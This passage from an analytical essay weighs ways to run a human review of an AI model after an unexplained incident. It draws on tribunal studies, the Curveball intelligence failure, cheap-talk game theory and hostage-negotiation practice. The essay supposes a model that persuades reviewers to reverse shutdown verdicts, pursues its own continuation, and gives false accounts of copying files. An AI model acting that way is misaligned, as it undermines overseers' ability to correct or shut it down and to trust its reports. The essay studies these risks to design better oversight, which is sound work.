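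Thomas and Genn (2013) removed that problem in *Understanding tribunal decision-making* by giving the same case to 66 real tribunal panels during their normal working day. The case concerned a ten-year-old boy with ADHD, whose mother was appealing against the refusal of his claim. Each panel received one of three versions.

| What the panel received | Panels that allowed the appeal |
|---|---|
| The original papers | 24% |
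| The original papers and a film of the hearing | 60% |
| The original papers and, in writing, the new information from the hearing | 50% |

The hearing had brought out details that were missing from the papers, such as the boy's medication, his behaviour at school and his violence towards his family. Adding those details in writing accounted for 26 points of the 36-point gap between the first two versions. The remaining 10 points might reflect the effect of seeing the mother speak, but they could easily be chance, since only 30 panels worked on paper, split between two versions.

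The study measured outcomes but could not measure accuracy, because the case had no known right answer. Thomas and Genn deliberately chose one in which the evidence was finely balanced and the original panel had disagreed. The panels that saw the film may have understood the boy's condition better, or they may have felt sorry for his mother. Panel members were also more confident after seeing the film than after reading the same information, but this shows only that a hearing feels more reliable.

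These panels also did not question anyone. They watched a reconstruction of an earlier hearing, so the study cannot measure what they would have learned by asking their own questions. It does suggest that when someone else's questions bring out missing facts, a written summary conveys most of the effect those facts have on the decision. For a company with a barrier, the danger is that deciders will rely on a file like the original papers, put together before anyone had asked what was missing.

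### What carries over to an AI system

The model in the example has no face or body, and if it communicates in text, a complete transcript contains almost everything its questioner saw. The executives therefore lose much less than a judge who reads testimony instead of hearing it. But reading also protects them less from being misled by a confident manner. The dishonest witness of 1924 fooled the juries that heard him by sounding sure of himself, but a model's confident tone is in its wording, so readers are exposed to it too.

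The research on lying also covers only part of the problem. Levine (2014) counts a false statement as deception only if it has a purpose of misleading, even an unconscious one. A model can give a false account of an incident without that purpose, by producing a plausible explanation that nothing in the logs supports. Wellborn makes the same distinction for human witnesses, who may be sincere but mistaken. People may be no better prepared for this kind of error than for lies. Levine's *Automated Trust* (2026) extends to AI his theory that people believe by default, and opens with students who used nonexistent references.

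The main loss is that deciders who find a gap in a transcript cannot ask the model about it directly. A gap that nobody fills can decide the outcome, as in the Curveball case before the Iraq war, when American officials relied on a source they had never questioned. However, the model remains available throughout the ten-day review, so the executives could send written questions for the contact staff to ask it. This would cause some delay.

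The contact staff can also ask the model the same question in many fresh sessions, none of which contains the earlier answers. A human witness would remember those answers and could keep to them, but a model without stored memories has to produce its account again each time. If one session in ten would give a materially different account, a single interview has a 10% chance of revealing it, while twenty independent sessions have a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

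Fresh sessions also let the contact staff use the same evidence more than once. A human witness cannot forget the log after seeing it, but the staff can show it to a model in ten sessions, withhold it in ten others, and compare the accounts. If the company saved the session in which the incident happened, the staff can also return to the same point repeatedly and ask a different question each time.

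Agreement across sessions does not prove that an account is true, because training can produce the same false answer every time. Different accounts may only be different guesses rather than deception, since a fresh session has no record of the incident unless someone supplies one. The staff would need to check each version against the logs, as they would with a single interview. But they can record the result in the file as a count, such as 14 of 20 sessions leaving out the copied files. The executives would learn more from that count than from one polished answer, and it contains almost none of the model's own words.

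## The Curveball case, in which the deciders never questioned the source

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American leaders relied on an informant whom neither they nor their intelligence officers could question. German intelligence refused to let the Americans meet its source, so they had to decide from a file. The result resembled a barrier meant to protect their judgement, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. The fullest account is *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the report by the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to explain why American intelligence had been so wrong.

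### From a refugee centre to the Security Council

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had helped Iraq build biological weapons factories on trucks. The BND questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001, using two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The BND sent summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which knew him as Curveball and distributed 95 reports of what he said.

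American analysts soon became more certain. In December 2000, they cautioned in one assessment that the claim came from a single source and that nobody could confirm it. In October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. A year later, the American agencies declared with "high confidence" in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the trucks to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the invasion began six weeks later. Investigators never found the trucks. In 2011 Curveball said he had invented them to help bring down Saddam Hussein, according to Fox News' *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein*, although the CIA had suspected that his motive was asylum.

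Only one American official met Curveball before the war. In May 2000 the BND let the official examine him for signs of exposure to a biological agent, because he had described a fatal accident at one of the factories. The examination was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English. The BND had told the Americans that a meeting was impossible, partly because he spoke no English. It also said he hated Americans, but his mother later told investigators that he loved them.

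The CIA asked to interview Curveball in the autumn of 2002 and again in December, and the BND refused. The BND did agree to put some American questions to him, according to Deseret News' *WMDs were mostly defector tales*, which doesn't describe what the CIA asked. In January 2003 the CIA requested transcripts of Curveball's interviews. The BND refused that request too, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007).

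### What dropped out along the chain

| From | To | Lost on the way |
|---|---|---|
| The BND | The DIA | Curveball's own words |
| The DIA | The CIA's weapons analysts | More of the wording, in a second translation |
| The weapons analysts | Readers of the 2002 Estimate | The handlers' doubts, and the fact that nearly all the reports had one origin |
| CIA officers who doubted him | CIA leaders | The sharpest of their warnings |
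| CIA leaders | Powell | Any warning at all |

Curveball spoke Arabic through an interpreter, sometimes English, and later some German. The BND wrote its summaries in German, and the DIA translated them into English and summarised them again. Some of the resulting distortion may have been serious. Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness had been present when an accident killed 12 technicians. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had only heard rumours of it, and he later told the BBC that he was not an eyewitness, according to The World's *Informant who lied about WMDs goes public* (2013). But the Commission records that he claimed to have been there, and the May 2000 examination was meant to test that claim. So either the mistake arose within the first few months, or the BND's version changed after the war. The transcripts might have shown which.

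Early in 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA it believed much of his story but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator. Both messages reached the CIA's weapons analysts, but the Estimate described him only as a defector whom the agencies had judged "credible". Its writers apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they meant he could be trusted.

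The Estimate also attributed the claim about the trucks to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the three other sources had supplied one each. One of the three took back his story after the war. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

The same mistake reassured the Germans. BND officials said that American colleagues repeatedly told them three or four sources supported Curveball. As he watched Powell speak, the BND supervisor on the case assumed that the Americans had much better evidence of their own. Meanwhile, CIA leaders treated the BND's official confidence in Curveball as a reason to dismiss their own officers' concerns.

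### The warnings inside the CIA

Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA operations in Europe, asked a BND representative about Curveball over lunch in the autumn of 2002. By Drumheller's account, the representative said that Curveball was crazy and probably a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this if asked.

On 19 December one of Drumheller's officers argued about Curveball's reliability with the CIA's leading analyst on Iraqi biological weapons, in front of an assistant to the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin. The officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. She also said the supposed corroboration proved only that he had been to the places he described. The analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst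 said at one such meeting that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and the officer shouted back that Curveball had got them there too.

The assistant deferred to the analyst. His draft summary listed five reasons to believe Curveball, and mentioned only further down that the BND might be losing faith in him. The officer had also been milder in her email than at the meeting, where she argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. In the email, she wrote that he had had "some access" to the information and was "embellishing, a bit".

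Accounts differ on how much further the warnings went. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator, and told George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone on the night before the speech that the German reporting had problems. McLaughlin does not remember the conversation, and Tenet says he and Drumheller did not discuss Curveball on the call. The Commission did not resolve the conflict, but it found that the criticism became less pointed in writing and as it rose through the agency. It found no evidence that any of the criticism reached Powell.

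Some officials knew only half of the relevant facts. Drumheller at first thought the BND's warning was "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the claim. The CIA's head of operations knew that Curveball was hard to manage but does not recall knowing how much depended on him. The weapons analysts knew both that he was hard to manage and how much depended on him, and they still believed him.

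### The interview of March 2004

A year after the invasion, the BND let the CIA question Curveball. The agency sent an officer who spoke fluent German and brought evidence collected in Iraq. He showed Curveball satellite pictures of a six-foot wall across the route the trucks had supposedly used to enter and leave one of the factories. When challenged, Curveball mumbled, said he did not know or suggested that a picture was fake, and eventually stopped talking. A CIA memo, *Results of Direct CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, reports that he cleared up few of the contradictions and that his manner suggested a well-rehearsed story. The agency could not rule out that someone had coached him. In May it withdrew the reports based on his claims.

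The interview settled the matter inside the CIA, but other evidence had already exposed Curveball. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, and American analysts had speculated that Iraq put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. In 2003, investigators in Baghdad learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. By January 2004, travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time of the accident, and most analysts had stopped believing him. The officer's questions worked largely because the officer already had the answers. Curveball's manner added little, as research on detecting lies would predict.

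### Which failure mattered most

The obvious lesson is that somebody should have questioned Curveball earlier. The Commission agrees that CIA leaders should have pushed harder for access to him, even if that strained relations with the Germans. Richard Kerr, a former CIA deputy director who reviewed the agency's work on Iraq, was more forgiving. He told Deseret News that intelligence often comes from people nobody can go back and question.

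Access to Curveball was not enough for the BND. It interviewed him for 20 months and, according to Kundnani (2011), never admitted that he was not credible and kept paying him until 2008. Handlers may also come to side with their source, which is a danger for contact staff too. Deccan Herald reports that in mid-2000 the BND questioned Curveball's former boss, who denied that the trucks existed or that anyone had died, and then confronted Curveball with the denial. Curveball claims that he recanted and that the BND continued to take him seriously. He is an admitted liar, however, and the Los Angeles Times wrote that the BND never tried to check his background before passing on reports. If the Deccan Herald account is right, then within months the people who could question him had good reason to reject his story.

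The DIA's collectors never tried to vet Curveball. They described themselves as a "conduit" and left the analysts to decide whether he was credible. The Commission called this a major failure, because analysts can judge whether a story is plausible and consistent, but collectors have to find out who a source is and whether he had the access he claims. Collectors can often do some of this without meeting him.

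The Commission mainly blamed the analysts' assumptions. The analysts were already convinced that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they accepted weak evidence for this and explained away evidence against it. The Commission called the failure to warn Powell a serious failure of management and leadership, but not the core of the problem. It also questioned whether so broad a conclusion should have depended almost entirely on one man whom no American agency had been able to interview, even if there had been no specific reasons to doubt Curveball.

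This ranking convincingly explains the Estimate, since analysts who explained away a wall in a photograph could probably have done the same with an evasive answer in an interview. It explains the speech less convincingly. Powell left out the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger after CIA officials told him of doubts about it. He would quite possibly have cut the claim about the trucks as well if anyone had told him what the BND representative said at lunch.

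German officials say they warned the Americans. Joschka Fischer, then foreign minister, wrote that Germany passed on the information but said it was unverified and "could be completely wrong", as quoted by Common Dreams (2011). August Hanning, the head of the BND, wrote to Tenet with his concerns, according to The Local. Tenet says he never saw the letter and heard only that the BND had approved the use of the material. Both accounts could be true, since the BND allowed Curveball's claims to be used publicly but refused to vouch for them. The BND representative later denied calling Curveball a fabricator, but this proves little if he had told Drumheller in advance that the service would deny it.

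### The dispute over political pressure

The Commission found no case in which political pressure made analysts change a judgement, and the analysts unanimously denied that it had. It did accept that the expectation of war made them more willing to believe doubtful information. But its mandate did not cover how political leaders used the intelligence, and its witnesses were not under oath.

The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) rejects the finding. It cites two analysts who had to leave the CIA's weapons centre after they pressed for corrections, and the more cautious estimates that the same managers and methods had produced before 2002. Neither argument settles the matter. The analysts lost their posts after the invasion, so their treatment is better evidence of resistance to admitting a mistake than of how the mistake arose. The biological weapons estimates had begun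 to rise in 2000, when Curveball's reports arrived, but they became more alarming after his interviews ended in September 2001, when he was providing nothing new to justify the change. Neither side claims to have found an order to change a conclusion. Staff at a company that earns money from a model could also know which answer would be welcome without anyone telling them.

### Checks that did not require a meeting

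Powell could have learned that the story was doubtful without meeting Curveball, by counting the people behind the claim instead of the reports. In the example of the model that copied another firm's files, 20 interviews with that model would likewise count as one source, however well its answers agree.

Someone could also have tested the story against evidence that Curveball had not supplied. UN inspectors entered the supposed truck factory three days after Powell's speech. In three and a half hours they found no garage doors where Curveball had described them, a solid wall around most of the building and no trace of biological agents. Curveball's personnel file was in Baghdad and couldn't be obtained before the war, but a company investigating its own model already has the model's logs.

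The people who collected the information should check the final text, which should mark the source of each claim. A DIA official who knew that one source had been flagged as a fabricator attended the meetings on Powell's speech, but did not realise that the draft used that source's report. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the Estimates, later began requiring the collecting agencies to verify the reliability of their sources. In a review, the contact staff could read and correct the summary before the executives see it. If a claim is withdrawn, the company would also need to attach the withdrawal to every document that repeats the claim.

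Finally, a person who doubts the source should be able to send the deciders a written objection that no one else has summarised. The email about "embellishing, a bit" suggests that an open invitation to comment is not enough. A better method would be to ask each member of the contact staff a fixed question, such as "Would you keep this model in service if its own account were the only evidence?", and put the answers in the file unedited.

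## Weighing the gain against the loss, with a worked calculation

A barrier protects the three executives from persuasion but leaves them with poorer information, as happened to the American officials who relied on Curveball. The calculation below measures both effects on the same scale. Its figures are invented, so only the method applies to a real review.

### The break-even point

Suppose that one in five of the models that come up for review is unsafe. Keeping an unsafe model in service costs the company 10 units, and shutting down a safe one costs 1. Executives who question the model themselves recognise 80% of unsafe models and wrongly condemn 20% of safe ones. Executives behind a barrier do somewhat worse, at 70% and 25%. If nobody persuades anybody, the average loss per review is:

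direct questioning: (0.2 × 0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 1) = 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56

behind a barrier: (0.2 × 0.3 × 10) + (0.8 × 0.25 × 1) = 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80

The first term in each line is the loss from unsafe models that stay in service, and the second is the loss from safe models that the company shuts down.

Now suppose that the model talks the executives who question it out of a share *s* of their "unsafe" verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right. In 16% of reviews (0.2 × 0.8), they would have correctly judged an unsafe model to be unsafe. Each reversal there adds 10 to the loss, so the average loss per review rises by 1.6*s*. In another 16% (0.8 × 0.2), they would have wrongly judged a safe model to be unsafe. Each reversal there removes 1 from the loss, so the average falls by 0.16*s*. The average loss from direct questioning is therefore 0.56 + 1.44*s*. This exceeds 0.80, the loss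 under separation, once *s* is above 0.24/1.44, or one in six.

Contact staff can also fail by suppressing adverse reports. If they suppress one in ten, the executives behind the barrier keep some models they would have shut down. The executives miss a tenth of the correct shutdowns, which adds 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.14 to their loss, and avoid a tenth of the mistaken ones, which subtracts 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02. Their loss rises to 0.92, and the break-even value of *s* rises to 0.36/1.44, or one in four.

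Nobody has measured *s*. The nearest figure comes from the robot experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, in which a plea raised the share of people who left the robot on from 2% to 30%. However, those people had no reason to think the robot was dangerous.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculation so far assumes that the barrier blocks all of the model's persuasion. That is too generous, since written messages kept about two thirds of the effect of a conversation in the experiments on political opinion. Suppose the model, through its transcripts, persuades the insulated executives to reverse two thirds as large a share of their verdicts as it would in conversation. Their loss becomes 0.80 + 0.80*s*, and separation is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds three in eight. The two thirds is a rough guide, because a shift in opinion doesn't translate directly into reversed verdicts.

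Under the original figures, an insulated review is no better than shutting down every model without review. Four models in five are safe and each needless shutdown counts as a loss of 1, so a blanket shutdown has an expected loss of 0.80, the same as the insulated review. If reports are suppressed, the review does worse than a blanket shutdown. Doubling the loss from a needless shutdown makes the insulated review the better option, with an expected loss of 1.00 against 1.60 for a blanket shutdown, and moves the break-even point only a little.

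| Assumption changed | Loss, direct questioning | Loss behind a barrier | Separation pays once *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 + 1.44*s* | 0.80 | 17% |
| Contact staff suppress one adverse report in ten | 0.56 + 1.44*s* | 0.92 | 25% |
| Two thirds of the persuasion gets through | 0.56 + 1.44*s* | 0.80 + 0.80*s* | 38% |
| A needless shutdown costs 2 | 0.72 + 1.28*s* | 1.00 | 22% |

Better questioning by the contact staff lowers the break-even point. If it raised the insulated executives' detection rate from 70% to 75%, their loss in the original example would fall to 0.70, and separation would be worthwhile once *s* exceeded about one in ten. Training just two interviewers can therefore make a barrier considerably more worthwhile.

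### What a biased party can still convey

The calculation treats persuasion as a single number. Economists have asked the more basic question of how much a listener can learn from someone with a stake in the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then acts. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending them and the receiver cannot check them.

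In the standard example, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. For a review, let θ be the amount of freedom that the facts justify giving the model, from 0 (shutdown) to 1 (full service). The model knows θ and the executives don't. The executives want to choose θ, while the model wants them to choose θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the one that side wanted.

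If the executives believed exact figures, the model would add *b* to every one, so rational executives would not take exact figures at face value. Rough categories can survive. Suppose the model reports only "low" or "high", with the boundary at θ₁. The executives then choose the middle of the reported category, either θ₁/2 or (1 + θ₁)/2. The reports are credible only if a model exactly at the boundary doesn't care which of the two it gets, so the decision it wants must lie halfway between them:

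θ₁ + *b* = ½ × [θ₁/2 + (1 + θ₁)/2], which gives θ₁ = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 1/10, the boundary is at 0.3 and the executives learn something. The boundary falls to zero when the bias reaches 1/4, and the "low" category vanishes. At any bias of 1/4 or more, a single message conveys nothing, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) also report in *Noisy talk*. The executives' best choice is then always ½, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

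### What a neutral mediator adds

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, 2009) add a neutral mediator, who hears the sender in private and recommends a decision that the receiver is free to ignore. They prove that the best mediator reduces the average loss to *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for any bias *b* up to 1/2. At a bias of 1/4, the loss is 0.0625, a quarter less than when the executives learn nothing.

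The mediator achieves this by sometimes making an unduly harsh recommendation on purpose. Blume and colleagues had already devised a rule that turns out to be optimal. At a bias of 1/4 it works as follows:

1. The model tells the mediator the true θ.
2. If θ is below 1/6, the mediator recommends 1/4.
3. If θ is above 1/6, the mediator recommends 7/12 nine times out of ten, and 1/4 the tenth time.

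A third of the models that receive the low recommendation deserve better. The average θ among all the models that receive it is exactly 1/4, so the executives have good reason to follow it. If the low recommendation went only to models below 1/6, the executives would give them 1/12, and half of those models would do better by claiming to belong to the higher group. Including the models that deserve better makes the treatment milder, which removes this reason to lie.

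This result supports a barrier less than it first appears to. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who merely relays or censors messages adds nothing, because the sender could do the same alone. Contact staff who faithfully pass on the model's answers are only relaying them. To produce the gain, they would have to give a harsh recommendation about one good model in ten, and no company could defend that to the people who built the model.

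The comparison also overstates the mediator's advantage, because it allows the model only one message. An hour's interview has many rounds, and a long exchange can convey some information at biases up to about 0.35. At a bias of 1/4, the best mediator still does better than any conversation of fixed length. Once the bias exceeds 1/2, neither a mediator nor a conversation conveys any information.

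*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) proves that when the receiver has only two possible actions, as in a yes-or-no vote, a mediator cannot improve either side's best result beyond what long direct talk achieves. It also gives an example with three actions in which both sides gain from mediation. On this theory, executives have more to gain from a neutral mediator if they can restrict or retrain the model as well as shut it down.

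The hardest case is a model that wants to stay in service whether or not it is safe. Faced with a yes-or-no vote, it would always send the report that gave it the best chance of surviving. Its chance would then be the same either way, so its report could not help the executives tell whether it was safe, with or without a mediator. Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study senders of this kind and similarly find that mediation can produce only outcomes in which the sender's payoff is uncorrelated with the receiver's belief.

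People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, senders who spoke directly drifted towards saying the same thing whatever the truth was, while those who went through a mediator tended to say different things in different situations. Mediation raised payoffs moderately. An encyclopedia entry by Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, describes another experiment, on conflict, in which mediation made people more truthful but no more likely to settle peacefully.

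### Formal and real authority

A barrier also changes who makes the decision in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their account, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which option is best. The superior chooses for herself if she succeeds, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse on her own.

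If the executives in the example had a 20% chance of working out for themselves what happened, and the contact staff had a 90% chance, the staff would in effect decide 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases without having a vote. The imbalance reinforces itself, because a superior investigates less when her subordinates work hard and she trusts their aims. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency, overload and having several superiors all shift real authority to subordinates. A ten-day deadline and a panel of three busy executives create all three conditions. If the contact staff rely on the model's own explanation of the incident, some of the real authority passes to the model.

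The executives could investigate everything themselves, but then the contact staff would have less reason to be thorough, because their findings would matter less. Aghion and Tirole mention a better option in a footnote. A superior who knows that one option would harm her can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. In the same way, the executives could keep the model switched off until the staff supply logs that rule out the most dangerous explanation. This works only if the executives can verify the evidence, so an assurance from the staff would not be enough.

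Aghion and Tirole's subordinate acts alone, but Jean Tirole's 1986 work on collusion includes a third party, a supervisor who looks for evidence about a worker and reports to the owner. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Because the worker gains if damaging evidence stays hidden, the two can agree to hide it and share the gain. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for disclosure as the worker would pay for silence.

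In the worked example, the company loses 0.12 per review to suppression, so it should spend no more than that on prevention. But a model can't pay a bribe, and the contact staff may protect it without any agreement, because they like it or their jobs depend on it. A bonus for adverse reports might offset those motives, but it would also tempt the staff to exaggerate. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, they could do so, because an interviewer's report is partly judgement.

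### Where the theory fails for a persuasive AI system

The theory of cheap talk assumes that listeners are fully rational. They know how biased the speaker is, work out how that bias would affect what the speaker says, and discount each message by the right amount. Listening can then never make them worse off on average, because they would ignore any message that did. The theory therefore leaves out the share *s* in the calculation, even though *s* is the main reason for a barrier.

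Dropping the assumption that the executives are rational does not always make direct contact look worse. Suppose they believe every figure the model gives them, and the model, with a bias of 1/4, overstates θ by that amount or reports 1 when it can go no higher. Their average loss is about 0.052, less than the 0.083 for rational executives who cannot believe anything the model reports, because the exaggerated figure still tracks θ. If the model always asked for full service, however, the average loss from believing it would be 0.333, four times the loss from ignoring it. The danger of credulous executives therefore depends on how far the model's aims depart from the company's, which nobody knows after an unexplained incident.

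The theory also assumes that the sender knows the truth and pursues a fixed aim. A model may not know why it left the test environment, and it may have no stable aim. In that case, a mediator's rule that removes the incentive to lie could have no effect on its answers. Training may also make a model more honest than its interests would predict, as people are to some extent. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) reports that senders in experiments consistently convey more information than the theory predicts, including when they write in ordinary language.

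The contact staff can check many of the model's claims against the logs, so one assumption fails in the company's favour. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie freely, with models in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A review involves both, because the staff can check the model's list of the addresses it contacted, but its promise not to do so again is cheap talk.

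## Dividing contact from command, as hostage negotiators do

When someone takes hostages, a trained police negotiator talks with the hostage-taker, usually by telephone. A commander who takes no part in the conversation decides whether to grant a demand, wait or send in an assault team. Police forces have worked this way for about fifty years, and in that time they have written down their reasons and made serious mistakes.

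### Origins and present rules

The New York City Police Department began planning for hostage incidents after the killing of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Its first plan stressed talking with hostage-takers but did not specify who should do it. In January 1973, four robbers held eight people in a Brooklyn sporting goods shop for 47 hours. The hostages survived, but various police officers and civilians had tried to negotiate, mostly without measurable success. By April the department had chosen a team of negotiators from its detectives and given them four weeks of training. The assault specialists stayed in a separate unit, and both groups worked under an incident commander. The FBI began its own training that year, and by 1999 most American police departments with at least 100 officers had adopted some version of the New York policy.

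*Crisis Negotiations Teams*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual, lets negotiators choose their technique, subject to the commander's review, but leaves every decision about hostages, suspects, deployment and tactics to the commander. In Britain, the College of Policing's *Hostage and Crisis Negotiator Coordinator/Tactical Advisor* describes a coordinator who advises commanders and manages the negotiators according to a plan agreed with the incident commander.

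These rules keep the negotiator from commanding. The doctrine also says that the commander should not negotiate, which follows from a 1981 article by the psychologist G. Wayne Fuselier in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin. Fuselier assigns all conversation with the hostage-taker to one negotiator and places the commander in a quiet area with no more than three advisers.

### Four reasons for the division

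A negotiator who cannot grant a demand can refuse it without making an enemy. The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin advises him to promise to try his boss, warn that it will be difficult, and report later that he could not convince him. The refusal then comes from someone absent, and the hostage-taker gains nothing directly by threatening or charming the person on the telephone. This argument from limited authority works best when it is true. The article warns that a hostage-taker who discovers a lie will lose trust in the negotiator, and a negotiator with secret power to agree would be lying whenever he mentioned his boss. (The honesty has limits, since the article also recommends pretending to give in just before an assault.)

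Contact staff can likewise tell a model truthfully that they have no vote and can promise nothing. The model then has no reason to bargain with them, but it still has a reason to win them over, because they write reports. Police need the hostage-taker to believe that the negotiator has some influence with the boss, or he would have little reason to keep talking, but a review doesn't need the model to believe this about its interviewers. The less influence a model thinks they have, the less reason it has to shape its answers to please them. The staff shouldn't overstate their lack of influence, though, because the executives will read the transcripts.

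The second reason is that delay usually helps the police, and a negotiator who must consult someone can always ask for more time. The article lists nine benefits of delay. For example, the hostage-taker gets hungry and tired, his anxiety tends to fall, his demands may shrink, and the police learn more about him. But officers also get tired and bored, and may take rash action to end the incident.

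Rapport can also cloud a negotiator's judgement. The article therefore adds a psychologist who never talks with the hostage-taker and who watches the negotiator for signs of strain he may not notice, such as a tense voice. It gives no data on how often rapport distorts advice. FBI officials applied similar reasoning to their director, William Sessions, in March 1993, a week into the bureau's siege of a religious group near Waco, Texas. A local lawyer had offered to talk with the group's leader and introduce him to Sessions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas*, Sessions' deputy advised against using the lawyer, partly because doing so would draw the director into operations and might impair his objectivity.

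Finally, the commander has to weigh facts that the hostage-taker must not learn, such as the assault team's position. A negotiator who doesn't know these facts can't reveal them by accident. But keeping negotiators ignorant causes other mistakes. At Waco, negotiators told the group that agents had seen a .50 calibre weapon in a window and instructed the group to move it, thinking this would reduce the danger. The assault team had planned its movements around the weapon and no longer knew where it was aimed.

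The article's solution is that the commander always tells the head of the negotiating team what he plans to do. In a review, the contact staff would similarly need a list of the log entries they should not reveal when they question the model.

### The team and its route to the commander

The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin recommends a negotiation team of four. The primary negotiator talks with the hostage-taker. A secondary negotiator keeps the log, passes on new information and takes over if the first gets tired. A psychologist assesses both the hostage-taker and the negotiator, and a team leader supervises the others and briefs the commander. The assault team's leader briefs the commander separately. These two leaders and a deputy are the commander's three advisers.

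In 1993, the FBI's negotiation teams at Waco had five positions on each shift. The secondary negotiator coached the primary negotiator, while two other people kept the log and wrote situation reports. The team still communicated with the commander mainly through its leader.

Many departments do not give negotiators that direct route. In a 1999 survey of American police departments with at least 100 officers, 56% of respondents had made their negotiators part of the assault team. In those departments, the assault team may filter the negotiators' advice before it reaches the commander, although the survey did not measure how often that happens.

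A direct route doesn't guarantee that the commander will understand the advice. In *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure*, Hugh McGowan recalls that he expected to pick his cases as chief negotiator in New York, but learned that the job meant negotiating with his own chief. The FBI eventually created a course for commanders because they may not understand what negotiators do and may get in their way, according to *Negotiation Concepts for Commanders* (Noesner, 1999). Noesner had coordinated the negotiations at Waco for most of the first month.

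### The siege at Waco

On 28 February 1993, federal agents tried to search the compound of the Branch Davidians, a group led by David Koresh. Four agents and several Davidians died in the gun battle, and the FBI then surrounded the compound for 51 days. On 19 April it pumped in tear gas. A fire broke out, and more than 70 people died. Arson investigators concluded that people inside had set the fire deliberately.

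Formally, the FBI followed the doctrine. The negotiators and the assault team both reported to the on-site commander, Jeffrey Jamar, and 21 children and two elderly women came out in the first six days. Two more adults left on 12 March, and Jamar cut off the electricity that night, although the negotiators argued that he should reward the departures. He later explained that he wanted the people inside to have the same cold, wet night as his agents, and to prove that Koresh was not in total control. Koresh's deputy told the negotiators that he had been thinking of coming out and had changed his mind. Nobody left for a week. On 21 March, after seven people had come out, the FBI began clearing the group's vehicles, again over the negotiators' objections. No member of the group left between 23 March and the day of the fire.

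A commander is entitled to overrule his negotiators, but the commander at Waco sometimes acted without consulting them, which was a more serious problem, according to *Evaluation of the Handling of the Branch Davidian Stand-off in Waco, Texas* (Dennis, 1993), a review for the Justice Department. The negotiators said that the first joint strategy meeting with the assault team and the commanders took place on 22 March, more than three weeks into the siege. Some of them believed the Davidians had concluded that the negotiators had no influence over the people in charge, which would have ruined the argument from limited authority. Jamar said that he listened to all sides, though not always in the same meeting, and knew of no failure in communication.

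Reviewers disagree about whether the pressure led to deaths. Dennis was not confident that more people would have left without it, and held Koresh responsible for the deaths. Stone, a psychiatrist on the department's panel of experts, concluded in *Report and Recommendations Concerning the Handling of Incidents* (1993) that the pressure may well have precipitated Koresh's decision to order a mass suicide. The timing of the departures gives the negotiators' complaint some support, but seven people left nine days after the power was cut, so the pressure did not stop departures altogether. Dennis also cites evidence that Koresh was sending away people he did not want.

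Waco also complicates the claim that distance improves judgement. Talking with Koresh had not made the negotiators unwilling to apply pressure. On 22 March they proposed escalating steps that ended with an announcement that tear gas would follow, although they still thought the standoff had a good chance of ending peacefully. Jamar had far less contact with Koresh, but his explanation for the power cut suggests that he may also have been reacting to more than the tactical facts.

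### What the Attorney General was told

The final decision belonged to Janet Reno, who became Attorney General on 12 March. The FBI gave her a detailed briefing on the tear gas plan on 12 April. Two days later she heard from military commanders, and from a doctor about the effects of the gas on children.

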